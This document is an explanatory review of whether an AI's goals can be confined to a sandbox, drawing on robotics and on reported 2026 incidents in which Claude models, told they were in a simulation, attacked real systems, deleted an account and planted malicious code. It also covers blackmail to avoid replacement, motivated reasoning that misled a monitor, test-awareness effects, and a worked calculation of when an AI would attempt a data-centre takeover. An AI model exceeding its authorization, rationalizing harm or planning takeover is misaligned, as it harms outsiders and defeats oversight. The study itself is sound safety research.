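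It would be better to record which of two blocks the arm heads for, or whether it presses the button to switch workspaces, than to measure success at grasping. Policies use such codes to adjust their movements, so an arm with the wrong code might miss a block that it was still pursuing. The edits also need controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to produce the intended course of events and to differ in effect from random edits and edits for the wrong target. As in the test with two workspaces, researchers would also need a comparison policy deliberately trained to pursue only simulated blocks.

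Such a test could show whether an objective includes a condition about being in a simulator, but could not settle every question of reference. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its meaning, and patching acts on the form. A network could encode the block's position in the same numbers whether its objective concerned a coordinate in the physics engine or a solid object. Every patch would then have the same effect under both readings, so choosing between them would require a theory of what makes a representation about one thing rather than another.

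## Language-model agents told that a real environment was simulated

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude language models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after it had told them that they were in a simulation. No robot study has changed whether a system believes its surroundings are simulated and then observed whether it carries on, but Anthropic later did something close with Claude models by editing the text they were given.

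### Seven runs

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag, from a target computer. Anthropic had told the model in each prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The target companies were fictional, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. None of the prompts limited where the model could look for the flag. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

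| Model | Runs | Outcome outside the exercise | How the model's reasoning described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, and it entered a security company's live database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files | Simulated, and finally real | The model stopped |
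| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a company's user data and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user account | Real, but part of the exercise | In the closely studied run, the model lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

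These models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Mythos 5 nearly concluded early on that its environment was real. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, it wrote that the public software registry where it planned to publish its package "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not okay, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It never systematically tested whether this was true. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

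The internal research model did run tests. After its target shut down automatically partway through the task, the model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) trying to work out whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It then attacked a neighbouring system that it believed was another competitor's target, and stopped when it recognized that the system belonged to a real company.

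Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and in its reasoning it described the people in the database as real users. It assumed that the company was in scope because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. 89 per cent of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time it answered that it had authorization to access the system. Its best guess was usually that the company had an arrangement with the organizers.

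The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going.

Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test. Those models had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, whereas the Claude models used a connection left open by mistake.

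### How Anthropic's account changed

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic largely accepted the models' accounts, writing that they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It attributed the incidents more to faulty test operations than to the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had then examined, had stopped on realizing that its target was real.

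By September, Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. It now thought that the models had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. It had also rerun the internal research model from the point where the model had originally stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

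METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based on that document alone. Most of the evidence about these four incidents therefore comes from the company that trained the models.

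### Editing the evidence

A transcript can't show what a model would have done with different evidence, so researchers test this by resampling. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, change something in the text before it, let the model continue many times, and count how often it takes the harmful action. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulates the results of the commands, so nothing reaches the internet.

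Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. Anthropic added signs that the systems were real or fake, such as genuine or fake security certificates, and then let the model continue for five turns.

At action 67, signs of reality raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of continuations whether it saw signs of reality, signs of fakery or neither. At action 58, it did so in between 74 and 89 per cent of continuations in all three conditions. In one continuation, the model wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway.

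Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when Anthropic made a blunter edit, adding one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. It then never published the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The other two models responded to different things.

| Model | Edit | Behaviour counted | Without the edit | With the edit |
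|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Details changed so that the company looks fake | Backs off | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | Backs off | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | Backs off | 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 67% |
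| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access is not permitted | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Acts on the company's system | 69% | 0% |

The internal research model behaved differently depending on whether its target was real, but the effect was reliable only when Anthropic wrote the conclusion into the model's reasoning. Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real, so further proof made no difference. It did respond to evidence about whether it had permission, and most of what it still did after the notice was read pages or data without changing anything.

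An explicit limit on permission also made Mythos 5 stop more often, but the effect weakened within three turns. Anthropic inserted a user message that restricted the model to systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns had followed the message, and never without it. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it.

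Each continuation follows a transcript that already contains misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and language models did most of the grading. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

### Evidence with and without its context

Mythos 5 could recognize the signs of reality it had dismissed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79 per cent of the outputs as real. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated only three outputs, about 1 per cent, as real. It had treated 72 per cent as simulated and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent. For the internal research model's long deliberation, the shares judged real were 66 per cent in isolation and 31 per cent in its own reasoning.

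This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw none of the preceding context. A model whose prompt describes a simulation has good reason to doubt the first signs that the environment is real. Suppose the prompt makes simulation 99 times as likely as reality, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, simulation is still about 50 times as likely as reality. After seven independent outputs, reality is slightly more likely, because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 99. So trust in the prompt can explain why Mythos 5 dismissed the first few signs, but not why it was still dismissing such signs a thousand actions later.

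This arithmetic fails for the hypothesis that the internet is a perfect replica. Such a replica would produce each output with the same probability as the real internet, so no output can count against it. The internal research model settled on something like this hypothesis. But a replica of the whole internet is very unlikely to begin with, and a model that accepts the idea can explain away anything it sees.

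As it worked, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, about 15 per cent by action 250, and near zero when it published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

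The model's reasoning could persuade other systems too. An automated monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the transcript with the chain of thought, and about half when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the commands and their results.

### Looking for unwritten doubts

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model had not written down. It used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in a paragraph of text. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found activations resembling those that come before words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences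 that called the environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in a matched comparison.

Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details and single words are hard to interpret. Some descriptions referred to the model building a justification for continuing. This may mean that the model was rationalizing, or it may just be an accurate description of the text, which did argue for continuing. Anthropic edited the text and read the activations without changing them, so it did not test whether any hidden doubt influenced what the model did.

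### The UK incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had attacked outsiders during its security tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told them to avoid using it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

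*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the system prompt for this test, which describes a capture-the-flag competition and does not mention a simulation. Mythos 5 nevertheless referred to the people behind the project as "personas". It could therefore form the false belief that the environment was simulated even without a prompt that asserted this.

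When a long task produces more text than a model can take in, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was not an authorized target and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or questioned it about the situation.

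With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The position of the information may explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Anthropic's finding that one plain line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Anthropic put the line immediately before the model's next action and then watched only a few turns. UK AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary, and the continuations could last 50 turns. That distance could matter, because Anthropic's reminder about scope lost more than half its effect within three turns.

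Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for their answers about the maintainer. In 12 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was synthetic, although the year really was 2026. All the invalid reasons favoured simulation, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should have made some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, and that the most likely motive was completing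 the task.

### Believing in a test and believing in a simulation

In other studies, behaviour has also varied with what a model writes about its situation, but not always in the same direction. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it had stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it had stated that the scenario was a test.

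Anthropic found the reverse pattern when it recreated the 2026 incidents in simulation, using capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Believing that its conduct is being tested gives a model a reason to behave well, while believing that nobody in its environment is real seems to remove one, so it makes sense that the two beliefs have different effects. Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately in a further evaluation, which put eight models into 100 simulated scenarios resembling the UK incident.

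Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32 per cent, but in 89 per cent it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 tried in at most 1 per cent of runs. These newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so they may not show the same restraint in situations that don't look like one.

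*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) studies a broader habit, metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. The paper tracks OpenAI's o3 model through a period of training that rewarded capabilities and included no alignment environments. During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In many of the tests, misaligned actions did not become less common.

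An OpenAI experiment suggests that a model may be more likely to ask whether it is being tested when something depends on the answer. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over training, the model reasoned about the evaluation much more often. This increase did not occur when a score below the threshold would block deployment, which gave the model no incentive to underperform. Mythos 5 also gave reasons for calling the maintainer simulated where those reasons were useful to its task.

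Training may have taught Mythos 5 to associate simulation with permission. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, it did something reckless or dishonest and called it acceptable because the website or application was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These websites were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulated environments may tend to assume an environment is simulated whenever they are uncertain. Mythos 5 excused its actions this way less often as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the training consistently rewarded the behaviour.

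### Three readings of the objective

The models' objective may have been to get the flag whether or not the environment was simulated. Mythos 5's steady 45 per cent fits this reading well. Its reasoning also included, five times, the point that a next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though never when it was considering a harmful action. But a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original action completely, and with that objective it should have made no difference.

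That result suggests the opposite reading, that the objective covered only simulated systems and a biased belief led the models to mistake real ones for simulated ones. A model with this objective should abandon a target once convinced that it is real, and look for a simulated one. Mythos 5 did so in 22 per cent of continuations. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the targets were real, the model always looked for simulated ones instead of attacking.

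The bias toward mistaking real systems for simulated ones counts against this second reading. An agent that valued only simulated flags would gain nothing from the mistake and would waste its effort. The mistake is useful to an agent that pursues the flag anywhere but has also learned not to harm outsiders, because it removes that reason to hold back. Opus 4.7 also counts against this reading, since it attacked a company that it described as real. And Claude models competently do real work, such as programming, which would be strange if they valued only simulated outcomes.

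It is also possible that the models were doing what they took their instructions to allow. Anthropic had asked them to attack something, described everything as simulated and set no limits on the search. Opus 4.7 left the company alone when the operator prohibited access. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target. But if Mythos 5 was following instructions, it did so badly, because it continued to attack the maintainer even though it wrote in its own summary that this person was out of scope.

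A combination of readings fits the results better than any single one. The agents' objective was probably to complete the assigned task, and training had added restrictions against harming outsiders and exceeding permission. These restrictions were weaker in some models than in others. On this account, telling the agents that the environment was simulated mattered because it seemed to lift the restrictions, and the objective itself did not have to be about simulated things.

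Mythos 5 used real systems to get a flag that was inside the exercise, much as the navigation agents that exploited their simulator slid along walls to reach their target. An objective that concerns only a sandbox can therefore lead to harm outside it, which matters for sandbox design.

Mythos 5's indifference to signs of reality is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can write that a target might be real and still treat this as unlikely. Let p be the probability that the model gives to being in a simulation. If effort costs little, an agent that values flags only in a simulation should continue even when p is low, like the robot arm with a small penalty for moving. Suppose instead that a flag is worth 1 anywhere, but that harming a real outsider costs 10. Continuing is worthwhile when

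1 − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 0.9. At even odds, the agent with the simulation-only objective carries on and the other one stops. Both would stop if they became certain that the target was real, so the experiment with the plain statement cannot separate them.

Researchers could try to separate them with evidence of intermediate strength, but they could not rely on the model's reported confidence. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent probability that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing given that probability, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent.

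A better test would remove the question of permission. Researchers could offer the model two equally easy flags, one on a simulated system and one on a real system whose owner had agreed to the attack. A model that followed its instructions would have no reason to prefer either, while a model with a simulation-only objective would choose the simulated one. The equivalent test for a robot arm is a choice between a physical and a simulated block.

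### How these models differ from a robot arm

Unlike the robot policies trained only in simulation, the Claude models had learned from a vast amount of text about the real world, including text about simulations. Anthropic also told them that their environment was simulated.

So the models' ability to operate on real systems is weak evidence about what their objectives referred to. For a language model, a practice server and a company's server can be nearly the same environment, because both may run the same software and return the same text. The main differences are who owns the server and who is harmed if someone breaks into it. The model may also have learned how such servers work from descriptions of real ones, in which case nothing had to transfer from simulation.

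In another respect, these incidents are more informative than the robot experiments, because the inference from transfer requires a system whose behaviour responds to where it is. The Claude models wrote at length about where they were, and the internal research model's behaviour changed completely when Anthropic changed the conclusion in its reasoning. A trained network can therefore make its actions depend on whether it takes its surroundings to be simulated, though it can be wrong about them. In these tests, the sentence in the prompt that said the environment was simulated remained there after the models had reached the real internet.

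## What the evidence means for confining goals to a sandbox

A working barrier would have kept the Claude models off the real internet, while a goal confined to the sandbox should have given them no reason to use the open connection. Engineers can build either without the other. A barrier, such as a disconnected network or a locked room, limits what an AI can do, whatever its goal. A sandbox-confined goal limits what the AI tries to bring about, and its supporters hope it would keep the AI harmless even when the barrier has a gap.

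*Review Love in a Simbox* (2022) discusses a plan that relies on a barrier between a simulated world and the real one. Developers would train an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) in the simulated world, shut that world down, and check whether the AGI had helped the other agents there or tried to conquer them. They would repeat this with new instances in more sophisticated worlds, then train a version in the real world and release it. The plan works only if good conduct in simulation predicts good conduct outside it. Confining an AI's goals to a sandbox requires the opposite, because what the AI pursues inside the sandbox must not matter to it outside. If sim-to-real transfer shows that learned goals tend to carry over to the real world, that is mildly good news for the simulation plan and bad news for confining goals.

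### A goal about a mathematical object

The bridge-designing AI from the start of the discussion may be described as a physical program that tries to put a physical computer into a certain state, in which case it might break into other computers to get more processing power. Or it may be described as an abstract process that seeks a result in another abstract process, the toy world. Whether a bridge in the toy world stands for a hundred simulated years follows from that world's equations, much as whether 91 is prime follows from arithmetic. Tampering with the computer can change what it displays, but not the answer. An AI with this second kind of goal would therefore have nothing to gain from our world.

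A 2018 proposal recommends steering AI development towards the second kind. People would give the toy world physics and materials close to our own, watch what the AI builds there, and copy it. When a copied design failed, they would look for the difference in physics that explained the failure, correct the toy world and try again. The proposal was partly inspired by an evolutionary program that was meant to design an oscillator. The program tested its circuits physically and produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A computer model of the circuit would not have included those signals.

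One critic asked why the AI wouldn't still want more computing power, which it could use to find better designs without touching the toy world. The proposer answered that the AI is also part of the toy world. In this view, the toy world is a mathematical structure, the AI runs on idealized hardware inside it, and humans only calculate what happens there. The structure contains no spectators or data centres. A plan to manipulate spectators would therefore waste effort, and an accurate simulation would show the AI dropping it. The critic found this clearer but wasn't sure it had changed any beliefs.

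The answer depends on the AI's world model containing only the toy world. Another critic doubted that a capable AI's model would stay that way. To plan efficiently, the AI would search for simplified models of its surroundings, and it could find one in which the toy world is a program inside a larger physical world. That model is false as a description of the mathematical structure, but if the AI tests it by trying to exploit a leak in the computer, the test succeeds because the computer really is in a physical world. The critic concluded that the toy world is safe only if it has a shorter description than the physical world and the toy world together.

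A simple toy world probably meets this condition, but a realistic one might not. A grid with six rules contains no evidence of anything beyond itself. A toy world that lists the measured strengths of ten thousand alloys contains patterns that a short theory of atoms could explain, and an AI that found the theory would have learned something about the real world. The proposer suggested fixing the AI's model of the world in advance. The critic replied that intelligent systems get their power from searching through hypotheses, so an AI that skipped this search would not be practical.

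Hardware leaks are a more ordinary worry. Quantum cryptography is perfectly secure in theory, but early devices sometimes sent several particles where the theory assumed one, and an eavesdropper could intercept the extras. The proposer was not very worried about leaks from the toy world into ours, because people already let information out when they look at the result, and the AI would have no incentive to exploit any other route. Leaks from our world into the toy world would be more serious, but the proposer hoped that enough error correction could make them as rare as necessary.

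The design that people copy might itself contain an agent. Suppose the AI designs a bridge with a control system that works out what sort of world it is in. In the toy world, the controller adjusts the cables sensibly and passes every test. In the physical world, it discovers people it can manipulate and computers it can hack. If engineers could reliably detect agents, they could reject designs that contain them. Alternatively, they could allow only agents confined in the same way as the AI that designed them. A reader objected that this assumes the hard part is solved, since nobody had said how to build in such confinement. The proposer agreed and said that doing so could be about as hard as building a general-purpose AI with the right goals, but did not expect it to be.

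### Shutdown, bounded tasks and a sealed room

*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* takes the possibility of discovery more seriously. Its AI considers two hypotheses, that the virtual world always follows its rules and that random bits in it sometimes flip. From our side, a flipped bit means that the physical world has interfered with the program. The AI also has a button that ends the virtual world and the AI with it. If it presses the button at time T, its utility is

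rᵀ × (u if the rules always hold, or 2 if bits flip),

where u, between 0 and 1, measures success at the virtual task and r is slightly below 1. If bits are flipping, the AI does best by pressing the button immediately.

How sure the AI must be of interference before it presses depends heavily on r. Suppose 50 more steps of work would raise u from 0 to 1, and the AI gives interference a probability of q. On the ordinary expected-utility reading of the formula, pressing now is worth 2q and working first is worth r⁵⁰(1 + q). With r at 0.99, the AI should press at once if q is above about 0.43. With r at 0.999, the threshold is about 0.91, so the AI would keep working even if it thought interference very likely. According to the proposal, the formula may involve unfortunate trade-offs.

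An earlier version was meant to let the AI know about the outside world but disregard it. The AI would look for the best action that a particular machine could compute, and it would know that it was that machine. If it changed itself, it would no longer be that machine, so it would not try to. But the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop anyone else from changing it, which is a goal about the real world.

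Other designs limit the job rather than what the goal refers to. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticizes the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals. In a talk of the same name (EA Global, 2018), Drexler describes AI systems as services, which do something that somebody wants in bounded time and with bounded resources. A translation service could know a great deal about the world and still stop when the translation was done. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that this picture still fitted well, although language models had developed in ways the 2019 report hadn't anticipated.

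*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a time limit with a barrier. Its theoretical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent plans only for reward in the current episode, so by the time it could affect anything outside the room, it has no more reward to gain.

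This agent's reward can also be interpreted in two ways. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator enters. It could then gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that later alters the memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both interpretations fit every past episode. A robot arm's reward was ambiguous in the same way, because it depended on stored coordinates that also described a block.

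Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing models of the world for the memory they use to track events during an episode. Each model starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where l is the amount of this memory and β lies between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a model that uses ten more cells of memory than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Tracking the outside world during an episode should take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that if it does, a small enough β makes the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

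The proof does not establish how soon that happens, and nobody could run the algorithm. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) compares it to minimax, a method of perfect play that is impractical for complex games, and offers only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. The agent also plans explicitly for the reward its designers defined, which a trained network may not do, as the maze agents showed.

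### Training a goal to stop at the edge

Engineers can't specify a network's objective directly. They shape it by choosing the training episodes and the reward. Domain randomization works against confining a goal to the simulation, because a confined goal requires a policy that detects a simulation marker and acts on it, and randomization makes such markers unreliable. Even when a marker remains, training entirely in simulation doesn't reward the network for using it, as with the five objects on a table. Training for confinement therefore has to include episodes marked as outside the simulation and reward the network for holding back in them.

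In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of a robot arm's training episodes take place outside the sandbox. The arm earns 1 for reaching a block in the sandbox, loses 1 for reaching one outside, and gets 0 for staying still. A policy that always reaches the block averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A policy that reaches it in the sandbox and stays still outside averages 0.8, so training favours this second policy.

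The advantage disappears if the marker is hard to read. Let d be the probability that the policy correctly identifies where it is, the same inside and outside. The restricted policy then averages

0.8d − 0.2(1 − d) = d − 0.2,

which exceeds 0.6 only if d is above 0.8. By varying textures, lighting and physics, engineers make d smaller. The technique that helps an arm work on hardware could thus leave it with no reason to learn the restriction. A larger penalty for reaching outside would make a less reliable marker worth heeding, but once the penalty passes 4, an arm that cannot read the marker at all does best by never moving.

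Robot policies can learn to tell two environments apart when they train in both, as those of Wei and colleagues did. A laboratory table really is outside the sandbox for an arm that learned in a simulator. But for an AI that designs bridges or attacks computers, the outside includes strangers' servers and bank accounts, where nobody can responsibly let it practise. Engineers therefore have to stage the outside episodes in a second sandbox.

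| Learned objective | Average score in training | Behaviour in an outside that nobody staged |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the block | 0.6 | Reaches for the block |
| Reach the block only in the sandbox | 0.8 | Leaves it alone, if it recognizes where it is |
| Reach the block unless the scene looks like a staged outside | 0.8 | Reaches for the block if the scene looks different |
| Reach the block unless the engineers are likely to penalize it | 0.8 | Reaches for the block if it expects no penalty |

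More varied staging would help, for the same reason that varied textures help a robot arm cope with daylight. It would still not meet Jakobi's condition for randomization, because all the staged outsides would share the feature of being staged. A small vision network is unlikely to detect this, but a language model that has read about AI safety tests may well do so, and its training would then teach it to restrain itself during tests.

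The penalty may also teach something other than confinement. A goal confined to the sandbox treats nothing outside it as good or bad, not even harm. The arm in the example has learned to treat reaching outside as bad, which is a preference about the outside world. That preference is probably safer than indifference, but teaching it is closer to ordinary training in what not to do than to the original plan of confining the goal.

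Even a correctly confined goal fails if the AI is wrong about where it is, as several Claude models were in 2026 when they mistook companies' real systems for simulated ones. The AI has little reason to guard against this mistake, because if it attacks a real server that it thinks is a practice one, it wastes only its own effort, while the server's owner suffers the harm. An AI that is 90 per cent sure it is in a sandbox may reasonably skip checking if checking takes any effort. The virtual-world design with the shutdown button improves on this because it gives the AI a reason to look for signs of the outside world.

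### Why a simulated goal can require real hardware

Suppose training succeeds and an AI values only what happens in its training environment. Some alignment researchers argue that this would provide no safety, because the environment runs on hardware in the real world. Once training ends, the environment stops, and the AI's immediate aim would be to restart it. It would also have reasons to make the environment easier, run it faster, run many copies, and protect the machines from anyone who might interfere. If it foresaw the end of training, it could start planning for this in advance.

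If an arm in the two-workspace test pressed the button to get back to its simulator, it would be doing a harmless version of the same thing. An AI that had no button but could write software and rent computers might find its own way back. It could also have a reason to act outside its environment while the environment was still running. An AI that wants virtual paperclips, for instance, would get more of them by taking over the machine and writing them straight into memory than by running a virtual factory.

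The argument extends to mixed goals, which cover both the simulation and the real world. Imagine an AI that learned to pick cherries in simulation and values simulated and real cherries equally. At first it picks real cherries, because it can't yet run its own simulator and knows that people, who care only about real fruit, would shut it down if it tried. When it becomes able to seize enough computers and defend them, it switches to simulated cherries. Before the switch, it would not have been pretending to value real cherries, so researchers who searched its network for signs of deception might find very little.

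Suppose the orchard yields 1,000 cherries a day, a captured data centre could simulate 10 million a day, and a failed takeover means permanent shutdown. Ignoring delays, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a day, a takeover that is certain to succeed but takes 1,000 days is worth only about 0.43 times as much as continuing to work in the orchard. If the AI becomes able to take over in 500 days, the takeover is worth about 66 times as much as continuing. So an AI that prefers quick results can work in the orchard for a long time and then attempt a takeover once it can do so quickly enough, with no change in its goal.

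Successful sim-to-real transfer suggests a mixed goal, one that both simulated and physical objects can satisfy. If a robot arm's objective is about the abstract feature "block", simulated blocks satisfy it as well as wooden ones do. This doesn't matter for a machine that can only move its gripper. But in a system able to run its own simulations, the objective that looked like a good outcome of simulated training could be satisfied without the physical results people wanted. Engineers could reward physical results more highly, but if the system could simulate 10,000 cherries for every real one it could produce, a real cherry would have to be worth more than 10,000 simulated ones for the system to prefer producing the real one.

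This argument has exceptions, though its proponents doubt they are likely. An AI might value only cherries it picks itself, so setting a copy to work in a restarted simulator would achieve nothing. It might value only a process it does not control, so taking over the hardware would destroy what it valued. Or it might plan only a short way ahead and have no use for a scheme that would not produce results until next year.

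Training doesn't particularly help with the first two conditions. In every training episode the AI acted for itself in an environment that somebody else controlled, so a goal would have earned the same reward with or without either condition. A short horizon is more promising, because engineers can at least aim for it by ending episodes early and giving no credit for anything later. The sealed-room agent depends on such a horizon. But its trouble with the stored reward shows that a short horizon still leaves open what the goal refers to, since an agent that is wrong about what its reward is can also be wrong about when the reward is final.

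### A program or a run of the program

The toy-world proposal contains a reply to the hardware argument. A goal "in the training environment" could concern particular runs of a program on physical machines, or it could concern the mathematical structure that the program computes. Running the program more times produces more simulated cherries but doesn't change the structure, so an AI with the structural goal would have no reason to restart anything, protect any machine or write paperclips into memory.

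The reply seems right about which goals would be safe, but it is much weaker as a claim about what training would produce. The two goals earn the same reward as long as the computer runs the program correctly, so ordinary training does not select for one over the other. Engineers could try to separate them by interfering with some episodes. For example, they might alter the memory halfway through so that the program records a collapsed bridge as standing, and calculate the reward on a second machine that nobody has tampered with. A policy that aimed at the first machine's record would then lose reward, but one that aimed at the second machine's record would not, and it would have as much reason as before to care about hardware.

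An AI's prior knowledge also matters. In the reply, the AI exists wholly inside the toy world, on idealized hardware, and reasons accordingly. A language model, however, has read about data centres, electricity bills and the companies that train language models. If engineers gave it a goal about an abstract structure in a toy world, it would have to hold that goal while knowing that physical machines compute its thoughts and that more machines would let it think further. The critic's question about computing power is hard to dismiss for such a system.

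So the reply is strongest for an AI whose designers explicitly specify its goal and its model of the world, which nobody can yet do for a highly capable system. For trained networks the hardware argument looks stronger, although it also makes large assumptions, namely that the system has a stable goal, plans far ahead and would accept great risks to pursue it. The robot policies show no sign of these traits, and as far as anyone knows, an arm whose goal concerned only simulated blocks would just stop.

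### The cost in usefulness

Confinement rules out some work entirely. According to the toy-world proposal itself, its AI could not work out how to prevent other people from building dangerous AI, because that takes reasoning about the real world. It also could not stock shelves or answer a customer's complaint. It could still do work whose product people can take out of the sandbox and use, such as designs, proofs and programs.

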